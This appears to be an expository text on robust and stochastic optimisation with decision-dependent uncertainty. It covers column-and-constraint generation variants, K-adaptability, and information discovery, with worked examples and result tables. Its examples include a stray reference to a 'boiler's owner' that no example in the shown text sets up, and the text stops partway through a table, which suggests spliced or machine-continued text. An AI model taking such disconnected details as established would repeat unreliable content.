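min over x ∈ X of c·x + max over ξ ∈ U(x) of [ min over y ∈ Y(x, ξ) of f·y ]

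The planner chooses x, the worst ξ in U(x) occurs, and the planner then chooses the cheapest recourse decision y from Y(x, ξ), the set of decisions that x and ξ leave available.

Suppose a hospital has staff for 60 patients a day and pays agency staff 5 for each patient above that. Between 60 and 100 patients come each day. The health authority can spend 100 a day on a nearby clinic that would treat some of these patients and leave the hospital with between 50 and 70. Let x be 1 if the clinic opens, ξ the number of patients at the hospital, and y the number that agency staff treat, which must be at least ξ − 60. Without the clinic, the worst day costs 40 × 5 = 200. With it, the worst day costs 100 + 10 × 5 = 150, so the authority should open it.

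### Adding scenarios one at a time

When the uncertainty set is fixed, a popular exact method is column-and-constraint generation, which Zeng and Zhao introduced in 2013. It relies on the fact that only some of the scenarios may matter for finding the best first-stage decision, as *A fast approximate column-and-constraint generation method for two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2025) explains. The method repeats three steps:

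1. Solve a master problem that contains only a few scenarios. Its optimal cost is a lower bound on the true one, because it ignores all the other scenarios.
2. Find the worst scenario for the resulting plan. The plan's cost in that scenario is an upper bound, because the planner can achieve it.
3. Stop if the bounds are equal. Otherwise, add the scenario to the master problem with its own copy of the recourse variables.

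Each scenario needs its own copy because the planner can react differently to each. The copies are the "columns" in the method's name.

For example, a firm stocks goods in two towns, A and B, at a cost of 2 per unit. Demand is at least 50 units in each town and at most 130 units in total. Once the firm knows the demand, it can move spare stock to the other town for 1 per unit or buy emergency supplies for 5 per unit.

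| Round | Scenarios in the master problem (A, B) | Stock (A, B) | Lower bound | Worst scenario | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | 200 | (80, 50) | 350 |
| 2 | also (80, 50) | (80, 50) | 260 | (50, 80) | 290 |
| 3 | also (50, 80) | (65, 65) | 275 | (80, 50) | 275 |

In round 2, the firm has learned to prepare for an increase in A and puts all its extra stock there. If the increase comes in B instead, the firm has to move 30 units. In round 3, it divides the extra stock equally between A and B and never has to move more than 15 units.

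*Data-driven Prediction of Relevant Scenarios for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2022) notes that the lower bound can't fall from one round to the next, because the master problem only gains scenarios. If the recourse is linear and ξ affects only what it has to cover, the recourse cost is convex in ξ, so at least one corner of the uncertainty set is a worst case. A polyhedral set has finitely many corners, and the two bounds are equal once the search returns a corner that is already in the master problem, so the method must end. The set in this example has only three corners. Realistic sets have far too many to list, but the method often needs only a few of them.

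Waiting is valuable here because a firm that had to fix its deliveries in advance would need 80 units in each town, at a cost of 320. But Zeng and Wang show that waiting doesn't improve the worst case if ξ changes only the prices of the recourse options and both ξ and y are continuous. Likewise, the boiler's owner pays at most 130 whether they wait for the repair quote or order the replacement immediately. Problems that meet Zeng and Wang's conditions reduce to the single-stage model, so the planner can dualise them as before.

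### When a stored scenario is no longer possible

The same method fails on the hospital problem. The master problem starts with no scenarios, so its solution leaves the clinic closed at a cost of 0. The worst scenario for this plan is 100 patients, which gives an upper bound of 200. With that scenario in the master problem, the cost is 200 if the clinic stays closed and 100 + 200 = 300 if it opens. The solution again leaves the clinic closed, the lower bound rises to 200, and the method stops. It misses the better plan of opening the clinic, which costs 150, because the master problem calculates the cost of that plan with 100 patients, even though opening the clinic would have kept the number to 70.

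The opposite error is milder. If the method had first stored the 70-patient scenario, the worst case with the clinic open, that scenario would still be possible with the clinic closed, but far from the worst case. The lower bound would therefore be valid but weak.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) identify two problems with stored scenarios in *Robust Distribution Network Reconfiguration Using Mapping-based Column-and-Constraint Generation*. A stored scenario may lie outside the uncertainty set for a new decision, or it may lie inside but no longer be a corner. In the second case, the argument that the method must terminate also fails, because the possible sets may together have infinitely many corners.

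The modeller could keep each stored scenario but ignore it for any x that makes it impossible. This corrects the bound in the hospital example. But with many possible plans, a scenario found for one plan might give no information about most of the others, and the method could check them almost one by one.

### Storing what makes a scenario the worst

Zeng and Wang's repair is to store a condition that identifies the worst scenario and to recompute the scenario for each x. The condition comes from the dual of the recourse problem. If the recourse problem is

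min f·y subject to By ≥ r − Ax − Eξ and y ≥ 0

then its dual is

max π·(r − Ax − Eξ) subject to Bᵀπ ≤ f and π ≥ 0

The dual variables in π work like prices for the requirements. The conditions on π don't involve x or ξ, so the set of possible prices is the same whatever the planner does. This set has finitely many corners. In the hospital example, the price of one more patient lies between the two corners, 0 and 5.

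For given prices π, the most damaging scenario ξ maximises −π·(Eξ) over U(x). When the search finds a worst case, the method therefore stores its prices. It then adds to the master problem a new variable for the scenario and constraints that make this scenario the most damaging one at those prices. These constraints are the optimality conditions of a linear programme, like those that express a follower's best reply in a bilevel problem.

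In the hospital example, the stored price is 5, and the worst scenario is the largest number of patients in U(x), which is 100 − 30x. The master problem now gives 200 for a closed clinic and 100 + 5 × 10 = 150 for an open one, so its solution is to open the clinic. The search confirms a worst case of 150, and the method stops with the right answer.

The argument that the method terminates now relies on prices instead of scenarios. If the search returns prices that the master problem already contains, then the master problem already accounts for the most damaging scenario for the current plan at those prices. That scenario is the plan's true worst case, so the bounds are equal. Every earlier round must therefore have found new prices, and these come from a finite set of corners. If some scenario leaves the planner with no acceptable recourse, the method stores a direction in which the dual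 value grows without limit, and there are finitely many such directions too.

### Three versions of the method

Zeng and Wang develop this idea in three ways. Their version of Benders decomposition uses the stored dual values π to calculate the cost of the scenario. It adds a single inequality, which requires the recourse cost to be at least π·(r − Ax − Eξ), where ξ is the scenario that the optimality conditions determine.

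Their parametric version also gives the scenario its own recourse variables, so that the master problem calculates the true cost of reacting to it. The two versions can differ even when the set is fixed. In round 1 of the stock example, the firm has to buy emergency supplies, and a price of 5 per unit in both towns is valid. At these prices, the Benders inequality adds a cost only if the two towns hold fewer than 130 units in total. It adds none for a plan with 50 units in A and 80 in B, although the firm would have to move 30 units if demand rose in A. The parametric version includes the moving cost of 30.

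The basis version describes the worst scenario by the limits that hold with equality there. For the hospital, this is the upper limit on the number of patients. A list of such limits, called a basis, identifies a corner of U(x) whose position can change with x. The corner may not exist for every x. In Zeng and Wang's example, the limits 2ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≤ 3 and ξ₁ + 2ξ₂ ≤ 5 meet at ξ₁ = 1/3 and ξ₂ = 7/3. If another decision changes them to ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≤ 3 and ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≤ 5, they never meet. The basis version needs extra terms that switch off the scenario's constraints when this happens.

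With n recourse variables and m recourse constraints, the Benders and parametric versions take at most on the order of as many rounds as there are ways to choose m items from n + m, whatever the uncertainty set. The corresponding limit for the basis version depends instead on the number of uncertain quantities and the number of constraints on them. The parametric version also meets this second limit if the decision affects only the right-hand side of the set's constraints and the modeller adjusts the prices slightly to break ties.

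These limits guarantee that the methods end but give little indication of how long they take. With only ten recourse variables and ten constraints, the limit is 184,756. Zeng and Wang conclude that two-stage problems with a decision-dependent uncertainty set are no more demanding than those with a fixed set, measured by the number of rounds. However, each round takes more work because the master problem now contains optimality conditions with products or extra binary variables. Their conclusion is therefore consistent with the harder complexity classes for continuous first-stage decisions.

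Zeng and Wang also say that the parametric version's lower bound is valid for any choice of M in the optimality conditions, since every scenario in the master problem still belongs to U(x). This holds only if at least one scenario satisfies the conditions under the chosen M. In the hospital example, the multiplier for the upper limit must be at least 5. If M limits it to 3, no scenario satisfies the conditions, and no plan is feasible in the master problem.

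### Tests on facility location

Zeng and Wang compared the three versions on a problem in which a firm decides where to build facilities and how large to make them, then assigns customers to them after learning the demand at each site. Each new facility raises demand at neighbouring sites, in one instance by between 8 and 12 per cent of the basic demand there. The limit on the total deviation from the midpoints of these ranges rises with the total capacity the firm builds.

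The instances had 25 or 40 sites and low or high building costs, with the high costs a third above the low ones. Each run was limited to an hour. The table shows each version's average time in seconds over the instances it solved, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

| Instances | Benders | Parametric | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sites, high costs | 25 (8) | 5 (3.4) | 10 (3.6) |
| 25 sites, low costs | 41 (8.6) | 7 (3.4) | 10 (3.6) |
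| 40 sites, high costs | 665 (14.3) | 10 (3) | 386 (4) |
| 40 sites, low costs | 1,299 (18) | 25 (3.6) | 199 (4.2) |

The figures for 40 sites make the Benders version look better than it is, because they exclude the instances it failed to solve. Over all instances, the average gap between its bounds was 3 per cent for high costs and 15 per cent for low costs. The parametric version solved every instance in 40 seconds or less. The basis version needed almost as few rounds, but its master problems took much longer to solve.

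In a smaller test, Zeng and Wang used an uncertainty set in which the decision changes the coefficients of one constraint, because installed capacity multiplies part of the uncertain demand. On instances with 25 to 40 sites, the parametric version took five to seven rounds and 15 to 68 seconds on average, depending on the number of sites. The other two versions, one of which has the best theoretical limit for this kind of set, solved none of the instances within an hour. The Benders version completed hundreds of rounds and still had average gaps of 35 to 45 per cent, while the basis version completed fewer than ten rounds.

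### Turning a fixed set into a decision-dependent one

Zeng and Wang found that it can be useful to replace a fixed uncertainty set with a decision-dependent one, although much of the work on decision-dependent sets does the reverse. In their example, a firm opens p facilities, of which up to k may later fail. The usual fixed set contains every combination of up to k failures among all the possible sites, including sites where the firm has built nothing. If a failure never increases demand, failures at these empty sites do no extra damage, so the modeller can add the condition that only open facilities fail. The set then depends on x, but the best plan and its cost stay the same.

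The stored information then applies to more plans. With the fixed set, the method might store the scenario in which sites 3 and 7 fail. The master problem can make this scenario harmless by moving a facility from site 3 to neighbouring site 4, and the method then has to find another scenario to rule out the new plan. With the decision-dependent set, the master problem identifies the open facilities whose failure would do the most damage at the stored prices, so moving a facility next door doesn't avoid the failure.

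Zeng and Wang tested this on 40 sites, using the original method for the fixed set and the parametric version for the decision-dependent one. The objective gave a weight of 0.2 or 0.4 to the worst failures and the rest to normal operation. The table shows the average gap over all instances after at most an hour and the average time over the solved ones.

| Facilities | Weight on failures | Gap, fixed set | Gap, dependent set | Time, fixed set | Time, dependent set |
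|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | 0.2 | 20.1% | 14.4% | 654 s | 290 s |
| Limited capacity | 0.4 | 28.7% | 23.2% | 465 s | 276 s |
| Unlimited capacity | 0.2 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 50 s | 45 s |
| Unlimited capacity | 0.4 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 255 s | 232 s |

For limited capacity, the average gap fell by 28 and 19 per cent. (Zeng and Wang state in their text that the reduction was 28 to 56 per cent, but their averages don't support the higher figure.) The conversion helps with the harder instances, but the remaining gaps are large.

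The conversion made little difference when capacity was unlimited, probably because of ties. Several combinations of failures can be equally damaging at the stored prices but differ in how much they harm a new plan, and the master problem can pick the one that harms the new plan least. When Zeng and Wang broke the ties in favour of failures at facilities with high service costs, the average gaps fell to 3.9 and 12.5 per cent.

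The modeller can also use a condition that is only a guess. If a site's demand doubles when it fails, failures at sites without facilities can be part of the worst case. The master problem still gives a valid lower bound if the set ignores these failures, because this only leaves out scenarios, and searching the original set gives a valid upper bound. Including failures at the three sites with the largest demand reduced the average gap from the original method's 21.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent for a weight of 0.2, and from 29.9 per cent to 23.6 per cent for a weight of 0.4.

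Zeng and Wang tried a more elaborate guess in the case where failures leave demand unchanged, restricting failures to the facilities with the highest service costs. The average gaps rose to 28.4 and 41.6 per cent, about twice those of the exact set. The lower bounds were often low, which suggests that the guess excluded the most damaging failures.

### Whole numbers in the second stage

Some uncertain quantities take only whole-number values. For example, a competitor either opens a shop next door or doesn't, and the range of demand depends on which happens. *Computing Two-Stage Robust Optimization with Mixed Integer Structures* (Wang and Zeng, 2023) extends the parametric method to uncertainty sets that include such quantities. The optimality conditions of linear programming apply only once the whole-number part of ξ is fixed, so the extended method stores each value of that part together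 with a list of dual values.

A pair can become impossible when x changes. For example, if the firm signs an exclusive lease for the whole street, no competitor can open there. Wang and Zeng let the limits of the uncertainty set stretch, at a heavy penalty. A scenario that can exist only if the limits stretch is impossible, so the model switches off its constraints.

They also show that the modeller can simplify these sets by moving any whole-number variable that x completely determines out of the uncertainty set and into the first stage. Doing this with a variable that x doesn't completely determine gives the planner a choice that belongs to the imaginary opponent, so the result is only a lower bound.

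Whole-number recourse decisions cause a different difficulty, because the recourse problem then has no exact linear dual to supply prices. Wang and Zeng handle this case exactly with a nested version of the parametric method. They note that, for fixed sets, nesting may drastically increase the computing time.

Zeng and Wang's earlier paper gives an approximation that needs less computation. It finds prices by ignoring the whole-number requirement and gets an upper bound by fixing the whole-number recourse decisions at particular values. They tested it on the facility problem with the option to open temporary facilities after learning the demand. The average gap was at most 0.04 per cent, and the average time was between 4 and 17 seconds. Temporary capacity cost five times as much as the most expensive permanent capacity, so the best plans may have used little of it, which would make the test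 easy.

### Fixing the reaction in advance

Before these exact methods, researchers mainly used approximations, including decision rules. A decision rule is a formula for the recourse decision y, and the planner chooses this formula together with x. The most common form is a straight line, y = a + bξ, where the planner chooses a and b. Using a decision rule removes the inner minimisation and leaves a single-stage robust problem.

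A plan with a decision rule is safe, because the planner can always follow the rule. But its calculated worst case may be too high, because the best reaction may not follow a straight line. Suppose a firm has to correct any difference between forecast and actual demand in each of two towns, at a cost of 1 per unit in either direction. The sizes of the two differences add up to at most 10. If the firm can react freely, the worst total cost is 10.

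Under a straight-line rule, the amount corrected in the first town must be at least 10 whether demand there is 10 above or 10 below the forecast. Because the rule is a straight line, the amount must also be at least 10 in the middle, where the forecast is exactly right. The same is true of the second town, so planned spending is 20 even when both forecasts are exactly right. With n towns, the rule gives a worst case of 10n, while the true worst case stays at 10.

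A rule with separate slopes for positive and negative differences gives the correct answer here but makes the model larger. The loss from a straight-line rule also depends on the uncertainty set. A straight-line rule would lose nothing in the stock example, where demand could only rise and the set was a triangle, because a linear function can match the best reaction at all three corners.

### Limiting the output of wind and solar plants

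Zhang and colleagues apply a two-stage model to a local electricity network. The operator first decides which lines to switch on and sets a cap on the output of each wind or solar plant in each period. After learning the actual output, it adjusts the batteries and the conventional generators. A wind farm that might produce between 20 and 80 units will produce between 20 and 50 if the cap is 50. The operator can enforce the cap by storing the excess in mobile batteries. The cap leaves less wind power for immediate use, but the rest of the network has to handle a narrower range of output.

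The physics of power flow makes the recourse problem nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues report that, as a result, an earlier method that adapts Benders decomposition to decision-dependent sets cannot finish in a finite number of rounds. Their method stores a formula that gives a corner of the uncertainty set for any choice of caps. It finishes in a finite number of rounds if the set is a polyhedron, and in their case studies it needed far less computation than the Benders method.

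The formula depends on a simplified description of the uncertainty set. Without caps, an uncertainty budget limits how far the outputs can deviate from the forecasts. With caps, each plant's actual output is the smaller of its natural output and its cap, but Zhang and colleagues apply the budget directly to the capped outputs. They exclude caps so low that the set would be empty, and state that the simplified description is then equivalent to the exact one.

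This is true if every cap is at or above the forecast, but it can fail for lower caps. Suppose two wind farms each have a forecast of 50 and a range of 20 to 80, and their deviations add up to at most 30. Both have a cap of 40, which satisfies Zhang and colleagues' condition. If their natural outputs are 20 and 50, the network receives 20 + 40 = 60. The simplified set counts the second farm's cap as a deviation of 10, so it excludes this case and implies that the network receives at least 70. An operator who relied on that figure could be 10 units short.

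## Decisions that determine what is learned before acting

Some decisions, such as drilling a test well, narrow the values still possible when the planner makes the recourse decision, without changing the uncertainty set itself. Researchers call this decision-dependent information discovery.

Suppose a firm must choose one of two projects. Each returns between 0 and 10, and the two returns add up to at least 10. If the firm observes nothing, whichever project it chooses could return 0. If it sees the first project's return, v, before choosing, it can take that project and get v, or take the other and get at least 10 − v. One of these amounts is always at least 5, so the firm can guarantee a return of at least 5. Seeing both returns would not raise this guarantee, because both could be exactly 5.

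| Returns observed | Guaranteed return | Average return if all possible pairs are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.67 |
| One | 5 | 8.15 |
| Both | 5 | 8.33 |

The observation raises the guarantee only because the returns are linked. Without the condition on their sum, the firm might see a return of 0 and learn nothing about the other project, which could also return 0. The guarantee would then be 0 however much the firm observed.

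Observation helps here partly because the firm can't divide its money. If it could put half in each project, it would receive half the sum of the returns, which is at least 5, without observing anything. This agrees with Zeng and Wang's result that waiting doesn't improve the worst case if only prices are uncertain and the recourse is continuous. Since even full observation doesn't improve the worst case under those conditions, partial observation can't either. Observation decisions therefore matter most in robust problems with yes-or-no recourse decisions or uncertain constraints.

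*A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) points out that work on decision-dependent uncertainty sets usually assumes that the planner sees an uncertain quantity as soon as it exists. In practice, the planner may not see it until later. For example, a task's delay exists only if a manager runs the task, but the manager may have to make the next decision before learning about the delay.

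### Telling scenarios apart

The subject began in stochastic programming with the 1998 model of production costs by Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff. According to *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu, 2020), that model places all observation decisions in the first stage, while Jonsbråten's thesis of the same year lets the planner spread them over time. Goel and Grossmann applied the idea to offshore gas fields in 2004. Seismic surveys give only rough estimates of a field's volume and extraction rate. To learn them precisely, a company has to build an expensive platform and start drilling.

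Most of these models use a scenario tree, a diagram that branches wherever the planner learns something. Each path through the tree is a scenario, a complete list of values for the uncertain quantities. Suppose gas fields A and B can each be large or small, which gives four scenarios. A company can drill in the first year and decides in the second whether to build a pipeline. If it drills only at A, it learns the size of A but can't distinguish between the two remaining scenarios, which differ only in the size of B.

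Under the non-anticipativity rule, decisions such as whether to build the pipeline may differ between two scenarios only if the planner has already seen something that distinguishes them. Without this rule, the model would allow the company to build the pipeline exactly when field B is large, even if nobody had drilled there.

When the timing of discovery is fixed, the modeller draws the tree once and uses a single variable for all scenarios that look the same. Here the shape of the tree depends on the drilling. The modeller therefore gives every scenario s its own pipeline decision y_s and makes the rule conditional. Let x_A be 1 if the company drills at A in the first year and 0 if it doesn't. For two scenarios s and s′ that differ only in the size of A, the constraints are

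y_s − y_s′ ≤ x_A and y_s′ − y_s ≤ x_A

If x_A is 0, the two pipeline decisions must be equal. If x_A is 1, the constraints have no effect, because yes-or-no decisions never differ by more than 1.

The model grows quickly with the number of fields. Ten fields with three possible sizes each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 scenarios, and every further field triples that number. The scenarios form about 1.7 billion pairs. If the tree contains every combination of sizes, only scenarios that differ in the size of one field need to be compared, since the other comparisons follow from these. That still leaves 590,490 pairs for each second-year decision. In a longer plan, each year needs its own constraints, because drilling can separate scenarios that looked identical the year before.

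In 2004, Goel and Grossmann proposed keeping the problem manageable by fixing all observation decisions at the start, which rules out drilling at B only if the results at A are poor. Their 2006 branch-and-bound method kept that option. Other researchers initially left out many of the non-anticipativity constraints and solved the problem iteratively.

### The values that remain possible

In the robust version, Vayanos and colleagues write the problem as alternating moves by the planner and an imaginary opponent. Let xᵢ be 1 if the planner observes ξᵢ before the recourse decision and 0 otherwise. Leaving out any other first-stage decisions, the problem is

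min over x of [ max over ξ̄ ∈ U of [ min over y of [ max over ξ ∈ U(x, ξ̄) of f(x, y, ξ) ] ] ]

U(x, ξ̄) = { ξ ∈ U : xᵢξᵢ = xᵢξ̄ᵢ for every i }

The planner chooses what to observe, and the opponent picks a list of values ξ̄. The planner sees only the observed entries and then chooses y. The opponent may then change any entry the planner didn't see, as long as the new list ξ still belongs to U. The set U(x, ξ̄) contains the lists in U consistent with what the planner saw. If the planner observes nothing, this set is the whole of U and the problem is single-stage. If the planner observes everything, the set contains only ξ̄ and the problem is the standard two-stage one.

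In the project example, the firm maximises its return, so the minima and maxima swap. If the firm observes the first return and the opponent sets that return to 4, the second can be anything from 6 to 10. The firm then takes the second project, and the opponent sets that project's return to 6. The opponent does better by setting the first return to 5.

Constraints on x can describe practical limits, such as a maximum number of observations or a rule that one test must come before another. If a quantity becomes visible without effort, the modeller fixes its xᵢ at 1.

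An older formulation treats y as a function of ξ and requires y to take the same value for any two lists with the same observed entries. Vayanos and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal value, but the older one is awkward to solve. A 2011 method by Vayanos, Kuhn and Rustem cuts the uncertainty set into pieces in advance and allows one recourse decision per piece. The result can depend heavily on where the cuts fall. Suppose a planner must state, for each of two numbers between −1 and 1, whether it exceeds 0.001. The planner needs only four answers, but if the method cuts each range into equal pieces, a cut first falls exactly on 0.001 when there are 2,000 pieces per range, or 4 million in all.

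### Preparing a few plans in advance

In K-adaptability, which Bertsimas and Caramanis introduced in 2010 for fixed uncertainty, the planner prepares K complete recourse plans at the start and uses the best of them after the observation. With K = 1 there is only one plan to use, so observing is pointless. If K equals the number of possible recourse decisions, the method is exact. For values in between it is conservative, because the planner could always react in these K ways and possibly in others.

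To compute the worst case for a given set of plans, Vayanos and colleagues let the opponent prepare a separate scenario for each plan, but all the scenarios must agree on the observed values. In the project example, the opponent prepares the returns (v, a) in case the firm takes the first project and (v, b) in case it takes the second. The firm gets the larger of v and b, and b must be at least 10 − v. The opponent therefore chooses v and b to minimise t, where t is at least v and at least b, and the minimum is 5. This is a linear programme, so the modeller can dualise it.

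The condition that the scenarios agree multiplies the uncertain quantities by x, so the dual contains products of x and the dual variables. Because x is binary, big-M constraints can linearise these products. If all the other decisions are binary too, the result is a mixed-integer linear programme of moderate size. When the constraints are also uncertain, a plan is usable only if it satisfies them for every value still possible. The reformulation then grows exponentially with K and needs a small numerical tolerance.

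A small K can be useful in itself. Vayanos and colleagues give the example of an emergency service that sends a few helicopters to survey a disaster area and then deploys its teams. The teams can train for only a handful of response plans, so a strategy with hundreds would be of little use even if it were optimal.

### Boxes, research projects and kidney policies

Vayanos and colleagues compared K-adaptability with the 2011 method on two families of random two-stage problems. In the best-box problem, an agent opens boxes within a budget, then keeps one of the opened boxes. In the research problem, a firm can start each project this year, start it next year for 80 per cent of the return, or never start it. The firm learns a project's cost and return only by undertaking it, and one budget covers both years. The table shows the average improvement in the guaranteed result over a single plan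 fixed in advance, with up to ten plans or ten pieces.

| Problem | K-adaptability | Pieces fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes | 177% | 164% |
| 50 boxes | 126% | 109% |
| 5 research projects | 119% | 56% |
| 15 research projects | 68% | 24% |
| 25 research projects | 45% | 14% |

(For 50 boxes, the paper's text gives 148 and 128 per cent, but its table lists those figures under 40 boxes.)

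A few plans bring most of the benefit. With 50 boxes, two plans improved the guarantee by 87 per cent and five by 126 per cent, and further plans added nothing. These runs took seconds, while the older method used nearly all of its two hours. The research problem is harder because the costs make the budget constraint uncertain. With 25 projects and a two-hour limit shared across all values of K, the solver finished half of the instances for K = 3 and none for K = 4.

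The percentages partly reflect how Vayanos and colleagues generated the instances. The values of all the boxes depend on the same four risk factors, so opening four boxes generally reveals the factors, and therefore the value of every other box. The baseline is also low, because the four factors can together reduce a typical box's value to zero. If the values were independent, opening boxes wouldn't raise the guarantee.

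Pandora's box is a multi-period version that can represent house hunting or interviewing job candidates. In each period the agent either pays to open one more box or stops and keeps one that is already open, so the choice of what to observe can depend on earlier observations. With 15 boxes and four periods, the best average guarantee, after deducting opening costs, was 4.27 with K-adaptability and 2.60 with the older method. The reformulation grows exponentially with the number of periods.

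The most realistic test concerns the United States' system for allocating donor kidneys. A committee must choose among policies that differ in many outcomes, such as the numbers of transplants by age group and deaths by race. Vayanos and colleagues used an official simulator to calculate 22 outcomes for each of 20 policies. Their recommendation system can select a few policies for a policymaker to rate from 0 to 1 before it recommends one. The aim is to minimise the worst-case regret, which is the largest possible difference between the policymaker's ratings of the best policy and the recommended one. A rating of one policy helps to predict the others because the model derives all the ratings from the same unknown weights on the 22 outcomes.

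Regret was scaled so that 1 is the worst case with no questions and 0 is the worst case with all 20. Eight well-chosen questions reduced it from 1 to 0.40 when the ratings followed the weights exactly. When the ratings could deviate from the weights by a total of 0.1, regret fell only from 1.32 to 0.9. With more than five prepared recommendations, the chosen questions beat randomly drawn ones in over 90 per cent of comparisons. The older method did about as well as asking no questions.

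Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2025) revised the set of experiments for the journal version of the paper. In summary, they report that the newer method uses three times fewer pieces in the recourse strategy than the older one, finds solutions 1.9 times better and runs 8.5 times faster.

### Where to put the sensors

The value of an observation can depend on which quantity it reveals. Paradiso, Georghiou and colleagues (2022), in *Exact and Approximate Schemes for Robust Optimization Problems with Decision Dependent Information Discovery*, give an example with three places that together hold a known total profit. A collector has time to visit places 1 and 2, or places 2 and 3, but not both 1 and 3. With no sensors, all the profit could be at the place the collector skips. Sensors at all three places guarantee half the profit, and so does a single sensor at place 1. If place 1 holds at least half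 the total, the collector goes there, and otherwise visits 2 and 3. A single sensor at place 2 guarantees nothing, because place 2 may turn out to be empty, leaving the collector to guess between 1 and 3.

Paradiso and colleagues solve such problems exactly when only the objective is uncertain. Their method searches over sensor placements and calculates the result each one guarantees. This calculation uses column-and-constraint generation with the roles reversed. It starts with a few routes, finds the sensor readings for which those routes do worst, and adds the best route for those readings. It stops when no new route improves the result. Unlike K-adaptability, the method does not limit the number of plans in advance.

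More information never lowers the guarantee, provided that the cost of each sensor is certain and the model counts it separately. After evaluating a placement, the outer search can therefore rule out a higher guarantee from any placement that uses only some of the same sensors.

Paradiso and colleagues tested the method on 258 routing problems with 10 to 31 nodes. It solved 182 of them within two hours, including every problem with 16 nodes or fewer. The remaining problems had an average gap of about 8 per cent. On the two largest networks with sensors at a quarter of the nodes, K-adaptability with three plans had slightly smaller average gaps than the exact method. They also tightened the K-adaptability formulation, which raised the number of runs solved from 405 to 502 out of 774.

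An example network with 16 nodes and up to eight sensors shows how much a small K worsens the results. In the last column, each method's sensors stay the same, but the collector can choose any route after seeing the readings.

| Method | Guaranteed share of profit | With the same sensors and any route |
|---|---|---|
| 3 prepared routes | 3% | 5% |
| 4 prepared routes | 5% | 6.7% |
| Exact | 7.7% | 7.7% |

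With four prepared routes, the guarantee is 2.7 percentage points below the optimum. About 1.7 points of this come from having too few routes, and the remaining point from placing the sensors badly. A planner who uses K-adaptability only to decide what to observe, then works out the recourse decision afresh, recovers the larger part of the loss.

Paradiso and colleagues then applied the model to Alrijne hospital in the Netherlands, where the pharmacy was losing expensive medicine crates. A pilot study in 2019 found the crates in other departments, though staff had suspected theft. The model divides the hospital into 14 areas, any of which may hold up to 20 per cent of the crates, and plans a collection round. For a two-hour round, preparing two routes gave no better guarantee than having no sensors. With three routes, the plan could use sensors in about a quarter of the areas, and with four,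 in about half. Sensors were more valuable for short rounds, which miss more areas, and less valuable when the model also used the departments' order records to limit how many crates each area might hold.

*Decision-dependent information discovery for robust cardinality-constrained combinatorial optimization problems* (Chen and Poss, 2026) studies a planner who selects items subject to a limit on their total weight. The weights are uncertain, but the planner can find out some of them before selecting.

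### When the planner knows something about the probabilities

A worst-case guarantee ignores how likely the worst case is. A stochastic model needs a full probability distribution, which is hard to justify for something nobody has observed yet. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, by Jin, Georghiou and colleagues, assumes only partial knowledge of the distribution. In its example of a landslide warning system, a slope without sensors has no records of its own, but planners may be able to use records from similar slopes to estimate its average soil moisture and the typical deviation from that average. The paper's ambiguity set contains every distribution that agrees with such estimates.

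Duality turns the worst expectation over this set into a robust problem of the same alternating form, with extra first-stage variables. Jin and colleagues apply K-adaptability to this problem. On research-portfolio and best-box problems, their solutions were on average up to 51 per cent better than purely robust ones under the worst distribution, and up to 49 per cent better on new data. These figures measure the value of information about probabilities, not the value of observing.

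The project example shows how the two interact. Suppose the firm knows only that the two average returns add up to at least 14. Without observing, it might choose a project that averages only 4, because the other can average up to 10. If it sees both returns and takes the larger, it gets at least 7 on average. Suppose instead that it knows each average is exactly 7. Either project gives 7 on average without observation, and observing guarantees no more, because the ambiguity set still contains the distribution in which both projects always return 7. Jin and colleagues' sets can't exclude that distribution, since they can limit how much the returns vary but not require them to vary.

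### Paying to reduce the variance

*A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (Abtahi, Rahimian and Khademi, 2026) models a firm that can observe demand to varying degrees. The firm decides where to open facilities and, at the same time, how much effort n to spend studying each customer's demand. Demand is normally distributed with a fixed mean. In the experiments, effort reduces the standard deviation of demand from σ to σ/√(1 + ωn), where ω measures how effective the effort is. The firm then learns the demand and pays to supply it, plus a penalty for any shortfall.

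For a fixed choice of facilities, Abtahi and colleagues prove that the optimal effort to put into studying demand falls as studying becomes more expensive and rises with the initial uncertainty. If studying costs more than a certain amount, the firm shouldn't study demand at all. Their best algorithm alternates between choosing the facilities and choosing the effort, and approximates the curved part of the cost with straight lines. With 10 possible sites and 90 customers, it found the optimal solution in 3 to 15 seconds, while checking every combination of sites took 509 seconds. With 30 sites and 200 customers, it took about one to two minutes, and a commercial solver's best solution after six hours was 3.4 per cent more expensive.

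Abtahi and colleagues describe the effort as learning, but in their model, unlike drilling a well or asking a question, it changes the uncertain quantity itself. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, and the firm has already built a capacity of 100. The average shortfall is 10. A perfect study would reveal 80 half the time and 120 half the time, so the average shortfall would still be 10. In the model, however, a perfect study would make demand exactly 100 and remove the shortfall. Information from a study can't help the firm here, because the firm chooses its facilities before it has any results and sees the true demand before deciding how to supply it. The model makes sense if the effort makes demand steadier, for example through advance orders. For a study to help by informing the firm, its results have to arrive before the firm chooses the facilities. Abtahi and colleagues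 cite a 2024 model by Ma and colleagues that follows this order: the planner first probes, then places the facilities and finally serves the demand.

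## Decisions that change probabilities

In a stochastic programme with decision-dependent uncertainty, the planner takes the expectation under a distribution P(x) that changes with the decision:

min over x ∈ X of c·x + E_P(x)[ Q(x, ξ) ]

Here c·x is the cost of the decision, and Q(x, ξ) is the cost of the best recourse decision once the planner knows ξ. The standard two-stage programme uses a fixed distribution P instead of P(x). With P(x), the planner has to know the distribution for every x. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) instead replaces P(x) with an ambiguity set that depends on x.

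Suppose two roads connect a town to its hospital. Each survives an earthquake with probability 0.6, or 0.9 if the council reinforces it, and the roads fail independently. The penalty is 100 if both roads fail and zero if only one does.

| Roads reinforced | Probability of losing both | Expected loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 16 | 100 |
| One | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 4 | 100 |
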